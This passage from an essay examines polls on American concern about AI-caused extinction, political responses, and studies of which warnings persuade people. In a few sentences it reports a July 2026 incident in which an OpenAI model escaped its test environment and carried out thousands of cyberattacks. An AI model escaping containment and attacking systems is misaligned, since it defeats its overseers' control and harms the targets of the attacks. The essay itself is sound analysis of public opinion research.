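| September 13–15, 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

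The claim that something "could potentially threaten" survival is much weaker than the claim that it "will cause the end of the human race". How the polls handle undecided people also matters. In YouGov's first poll, 13 percent gave no opinion, compared with about 2 percent in Quinnipiac's. Excluding them, concern was about 53 percent in 2023 and 74 percent in 2026. The remaining gap could come from the wording, a real change in opinion, or both.

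Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals but not among conservatives. The share concerned went from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

This divide seems to be recent. In data from October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. But in a YouGov poll from September 18–21, 2026, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap was narrower in the Politico poll, where 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate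 risk.

In a Quinnipiac poll, Americans were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent). The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, hardly changed from March, even though the summer's incidents and Coxon's post had received wide news coverage.

Respondents mostly wanted AI development to slow down. Public First found that 48 percent favored pausing development and 31 percent favored continuing it. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered more options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they delayed progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to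 stopping it.

A politician can't tell from these answers how many votes depend on the issue. The Argument's poll came three months before Coxon's post, so AI may have risen above 6 percent since, but people can worry more about AI without making it a higher priority. The day after Hubinger's reply, the technology reporter Emily Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what to do. Sandberg would call that practical silliness. Voters can fully believe a warning and still put healthcare first if they see nothing to vote for that would address it.

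### What politicians did

Some politicians and activists had begun to act before September. In May, more than 60 conservative allies of President Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him to require government testing and approval of advanced AI before release, according to the OECD's *Trump Allies Urge Mandatory Government Testing for Advanced AI Systems* (2026). On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI because he worried it could weaken America's advantage, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*. In July, after an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and carried out thousands of cyberattacks, he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", but said he didn't want to come second to China (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*, 2026).

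Members of Congress reacted quickly to Coxon's post. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had been working on it before the post. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

According to The Express Tribune, Trump continued to dismiss warnings about existential risk and treat AI as an economic priority, while Republicans and Democrats in Washington debated how to add safeguards without falling behind China. A photograph published with Serazio's article shows Trump briefing reporters, with Amodei looking on, after he met AI executives at the White House on September 29.

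A president gives up little by meeting people who warn of extinction from AI, and the meeting restrains nobody. But Trump fears regulation could make the United States lose its lead, and a country that slows down alone bears the whole loss.

### Why did people start to listen?

If people had been dismissing warnings about AI because they sounded like science fiction, something must have weakened that reaction. New evidence appeared, insiders spoke out, and people could see that others were worried, all at nearly the same time.

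The new evidence was the summer's incidents. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes how they affected one person. The writer helped make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found the book increasingly silly, especially the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a test. After AI systems did roughly that, the writer stopped finding it funny. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that the summer's events, together with faster progress in AI, helped to raise awareness. But the letter from 1,100 employees also came out that July, and the public learned of every incident through alarmed news coverage.

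Insiders had warned of extinction for years with less effect. Concern in YouGov's polls was no higher six months after the 2023 statement than before it. The warnings in September 2026 perhaps had more effect because current employees answered in public and gave a number. Many readers may not have known that AI's builders believed it could cause extinction, in which case they can't have been dismissing that belief as silly. In *Will AI kill us all?*, Doyle (2026) thought the biggest surprise was how few people already knew.

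The third explanation comes from the smoke experiment, in which people stayed calm because everyone else looked calm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the September episode a preference cascade, which happens when people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once they see others do so. Coxon's claim about private fear fits that description well, but the explanation applies best to people inside the companies. It is less clear that the public had much to hide, since nearly half of Americans told a pollster in 2023 that they were concerned. However, an anonymous poll would not show whether people were embarrassed to say so publicly.

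The polls don't show which of these explanations is right. All three changes happened within about ten weeks, the pollsters mostly asked different people different questions, and hardly any asked respondents why they were worried. The partisan gap does suggest that new evidence isn't the full explanation, because liberals and conservatives lived through the same incidents but only liberals became more concerned. Conservatives may have been following Trump, or liberals may have turned against AI companies for other reasons.

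Some people who find the idea of extinction from AI silly are well informed. Goedecke has followed the debate for his whole adult life and has read Yudkowsky's million-word series of essays. He defends the researchers' sincerity and thinks recent AI behavior supports many of their early worries. He still finds extinction "too silly to credit", and says that when a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing argument, he goes with the intuition. Neither he nor Newport fits the account in which ridicule works by keeping people from the evidence. Newport doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent, but he was angry enough about the risks they do pose to suggest that Congress step in.

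People who have thought about the question at length seem to disagree for more ordinary reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. It compared the reasoning behind each opposing pair to find the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if all the others were settled.

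| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

The speakers talked a lot about current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks doom is nearly certain, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

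The study covers only guests who agreed to discuss AI for hours, so it can't show how often ridicule prevents such conversations. The researchers also analyzed only what speakers said, which may differ from what moved them. Still, the result is hopeful in one respect, because better evidence could settle a dispute about forecasts and mechanisms. Koçak and colleagues warn that such disputes may instead become conflicts of identity. YouGov's figures have risen 19 points among liberals since 2023 and stayed the same among conservatives, which suggests that this may already be happening.

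## What persuades people to take extinction risk from AI seriously?

Campaigners who want governments to reduce extinction risk from AI disagree about how much to talk about extinction. Some name it outright, as Yudkowsky and Soares did with the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others would start with harms people already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, and build support for laws that would also guard against something worse. Both approaches have some evidence behind them, though much of it comes from small tests or from people with a stake in the answer.

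### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for starting with present harms. They take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so the paper is advice to people who share their concern. Two of the four work on AI safety at the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

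They think warnings of extinction fail for three psychological reasons:

- Reminders of death make people anxious, so they avoid the subject or cling harder to what they already believe. Psychologists call this terror management theory.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

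Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI. The point about death also fits poorly with one of their own examples, that people searched online far more for news about AI and suicide than about AI and extinction. Perhaps people avoid thinking about their own deaths but not about other people's.

They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that raised interest in an issue. They explain this exception by saying that millions of people had experienced the devastation of the Second World War. But the film was made for American television, and few Americans had lived in a bombed city.

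An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages to find out which were best at getting people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times on average.

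Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people tended to pick the other three themes as least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could make the whole theme do poorly. Mental health did poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people would have picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

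The test also measures only which messages people prefer to others, so one theme has to come last even if every theme is persuasive. Suppose that 2 percent of people would sign a petition without any message, 6 percent after reading about extinction and 7 percent after reading about jobs. The message about jobs would rank first, but the one about extinction would still have tripled the number of signatures. An average can hide a minority who respond strongly to extinction, and a campaign may need a few thousand committed activists more than mild approval from everyone.

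People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely saw losing a job to AI as a political matter and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry instead that warnings of extinction attract too much attention. Price quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

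Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

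The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. A larger experiment found no such drop.

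Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, which is reasonable. But they also thought the two would have about equally significant effects if they happened. This looks like scope insensitivity, although a ten-point scale doesn't let people rate one harm as a thousand times worse than another.

These results give campaigners little reason to fear that talking about extinction will make people care less about bias or jobs. They don't show whether Trippenbach and colleagues' plan would work, since it depends on concern about present harms leading to protection from extinction.

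### An evening at Harvard

Soares argued directly for the risk at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

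The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because people chose from ranges and the median moved up one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 percent. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

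People who had known less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The experts' result means little, because only two of them changed their answers. Newcomers gained the most confidence in their estimates, which is a little worrying because they had spent only an hour with one speaker. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have said they had known little because they had just learned a lot.

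The audience was unusually worried about AI even before Soares spoke. Their median estimate was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, and 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have raised their estimates because they sensed that the speaker wanted them to, though they answered anonymously. There was also no comparison group. Still, people who chose to hear a blunt warning mostly didn't recoil from it, although terror management theory might lead one to expect that they would.

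### Arguments, numbers and messengers

Written arguments had a much smaller effect on people who hadn't volunteered for a talk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

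One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Readers found it the third most compelling, even though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This is a further reason to be cautious about the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked people which messages they found compelling, not whether any message had changed their minds.

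In the first poll, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. A campaigner's message may therefore persuade people in a test but fail in public, where opponents can reply. Kestin raised objections at Harvard too, but Soares was there to answer them.

The argument that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent, did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. The median participant's initial estimate was 11 percent, so a reader of the post suggested that the experts' figure led people to lower their estimates. If so, telling the public that experts put the risk at 5 percent may reassure them.

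The answer format also affected people's estimates, which were much lower when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1 percent" than when they used a slider or typed a number. This shows how to change the estimates people report, but it doesn't show how to change their minds. To test the wording of a warning, researchers could tell one group that the risk was 5 percent and another that it was 1 in 20, then see which group gave it more priority.

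Asking people whether they have changed their minds makes persuasion look more effective than comparing their answers does. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 percent of people who read a three-minute article on superintelligence said afterward that they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

The best evidence on whose warnings persuade people comes from focus groups that the research company Engagious held with liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script that moved from present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to catastrophe and then to proposed regulations. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal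 dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

For August, the company replaced the executives with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed like conjecture to them in July, but now it seemed real.

The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but didn't dismiss the warning. This suggests that campaigners can sometimes reduce ridicule by mentioning the resemblance to science fiction themselves. But the company also changed the messenger and the evidence, and it didn't assign people to the scripts at random, so it is impossible to say which change helped.

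### Making the danger personal

If people ignore extinction because it seems unrelated to their own lives, making it personal should help. Researchers have tested this idea on other risks, with mixed results.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own life after an imagined disruptive event, with an AI system suggesting details that fit their circumstances. The event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people), and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 people). Control groups read an expert's story on a related subject or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

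Writing about the risk made it feel closer in both experiments, by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations compared with writing about something unrelated. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. In the science experiment, the effect on attitudes was close to zero among people who already knew the subject fairly well.

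A climate experiment with 1,654 people had more discouraging results. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual report with letters from an imaginary person or child living in the future. The letters didn't increase support for climate policy or willingness to donate to a reforestation charity, and making them more personal didn't help.

So a risk can feel closer without people wanting to do more about it. For people who know little about AI, the topic may be more like satellites than science funding, but Americans have already begun to divide over AI along political lines. It may also be harder to write a vivid story about extinction than about a missed appointment, because the story ends when everyone dies.

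### What practitioners advise

In his Oxford Uehiro Centre post, Sandberg describes four ways to keep a warning from sounding silly, each with a cost:

- Researchers can use dull language, such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions". Newspapers will then leave them alone, but officials and funders may not care about the work either.
- They can talk only to important people, who are often even more afraid of looking foolish.
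- They can leave out anything radical. They will then have to hush colleagues who mention the radical parts, which may be the most important ones.
- They can lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next. Sandberg thinks this is perhaps the best method, but it doesn't fit into a soundbite and may take a lifetime.

All four methods are meant to prevent ridicule, so they won't help with a voter who already believes the warning but still puts healthcare first. The slow method is also of little use to anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

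Peter Sandman, who has advised organizations on how to talk about risk for more than 40 years, thinks the usual obstacle is emotional. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016) uses "outrage" to mean how upset a danger makes people. He believes people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset about it, not the other way around. By his account, people began wearing seat belts less because of statistics than to avoid a ticket and set an example for their children. His view fits the finding that training in expected value did not change how people ranked extinction.

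He lists five reasons why extinction doesn't produce enough outrage. People may find the danger so frightening that they deny it, feel that nothing can be done, or think it isn't their responsibility. They may round a very small probability down to zero, or dislike the proposed precautions more than they fear the danger. Only one of these reasons has much to do with probability, and each calls for a different response. Someone in denial needs gentler treatment, while someone who feels helpless needs something useful to do. Describing the danger more vividly could worsen both denial and helplessness.

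Sandman also says that people who are torn between how awful a danger is and how unlikely it is tend to argue with whichever point they hear, as if on a seesaw. He therefore advises campaigners who want to worry such people to say "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is", and let them reply that it is still awful. He cites no experiment showing that this works for extinction, and campaigners who think AI will probably kill everyone couldn't say it honestly.

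PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* is a guide by a group that campaigns to pause the development of AI. It covers more of the causes of neglect than Sandberg's or Sandman's advice:

| Cause of neglect | PauseAI's response |
|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | Be patient with people who laugh or call the warning a cult |
| Past predictions of doom failed | Understand why this makes people doubt the warning |
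| The number of deaths is too large to feel | Talk about friends and family instead of humanity |
| People feel powerless | Offer actions such as writing a letter, donating or joining a protest |

The advice about friends and family is probably the best answer to Yudkowsky's "separate magisterium", because it presents extinction as the deaths of particular people rather than an abstract ending. Giving people something to do addresses what Sandberg calls practical silliness. The guide also gives some evidence that experts felt social pressure. The AI researcher Jeff Clune said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit being worried.

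However, PauseAI is too quick to explain disagreement psychologically. Its guide attributes disbelief to denial, cognitive dissonance and a wish to feel special, and has little about people who have considered the arguments and found them weak. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons given by Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Among them, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8 percent thought AI would stay under human control, and many said other threats were more urgent. Campaigners can answer these objections with evidence, but not by attributing them to psychological causes.

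### Is it honest to lead with lesser harms?

A campaigner who talks about jobs isn't lying if the claims are true, even if extinction worries them more. People often begin with what their listeners care about. But the campaign is misleading if supporters believe that jobs are the reason for it and would feel tricked if they learned otherwise. They could easily find out, since Trippenbach and colleagues have published their reasoning. A quarter of Americans already think warnings of extinction from AI are marketing, and a hidden motive would give them another reason for suspicion.

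Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws written to address present harms will include safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Harm to teenagers is a good reason to regulate chatbots, but some measures, such as a ban on superintelligence, are hard to justify without mentioning extinction. Anyone who wants a ban will eventually have to explain that risk.

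The script that Engagious tested avoids most of this problem because it starts with present harms and then moves to a plain statement that AI might threaten humanity. Engagious also found that participants supported its six proposed measures, such as government testing and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only measures like these may not need to persuade anyone about extinction, but doesn't need to hide the concern either.

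Direct warnings can mislead in another way, by exaggerating. Sandman describes a 2016 report in which the Global Priorities Project, a research group, said a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash, if one estimate was correct. That estimate, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, was actually a modeling assumption from a British review of climate economics. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison, a critic traced the number to its source, and both the group and the magazine had to publish corrections. Sandman thinks the report's main point survived, but the controversy was about the number.

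Past mistakes can also hurt a speaker's credibility years later. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plans, complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had played down the importance of computing power. Being wrong about how people would build AI is a fair reason to give someone's confident forecasts less weight, but it doesn't make them wrong about AI's dangers.

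Even an honest warning will often look like a false alarm, because if AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't. If a listener starts out thinking the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent, a decade without disaster should lower the probability they give the higher figure only from 50 to about 48 percent. Many people would probably decide instead that the warning had been wrong. Campaigners could guard against this by saying at the start that the disaster probably won't happen within the decade, though this would make the warning less striking.

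### Does any of it last?

In the tests of warnings about AI, people answered during or soon after the session, so it is hard to know whether the warnings changed how they ranked AI among other problems months later, or how they voted. Sandman says it is fairly easy to frighten people about a new danger for a while, but they soon put it in context and calm down. He says it is much harder to get them upset enough to act on a familiar danger, and repeats the conventional view that this takes at least a generation. If he is right, the alarm of September 2026 could fade without changing many votes.

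In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 Americans by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 political issues, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Campaign organizers who only compare opinion before and after their advertisements could therefore take credit for a rise that would have happened anyway.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear about extinction, present harms, both, or neither. Several months later, researchers would ask them to name their top two issues and choose between candidates with different AI policies. In mid-2026, about 6 percent of voters put AI in their top two. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 8 percent, the experiment would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to stay until the end, or about 10,000 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited slightly more than that for their three experiments,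 so a test of this size is feasible.
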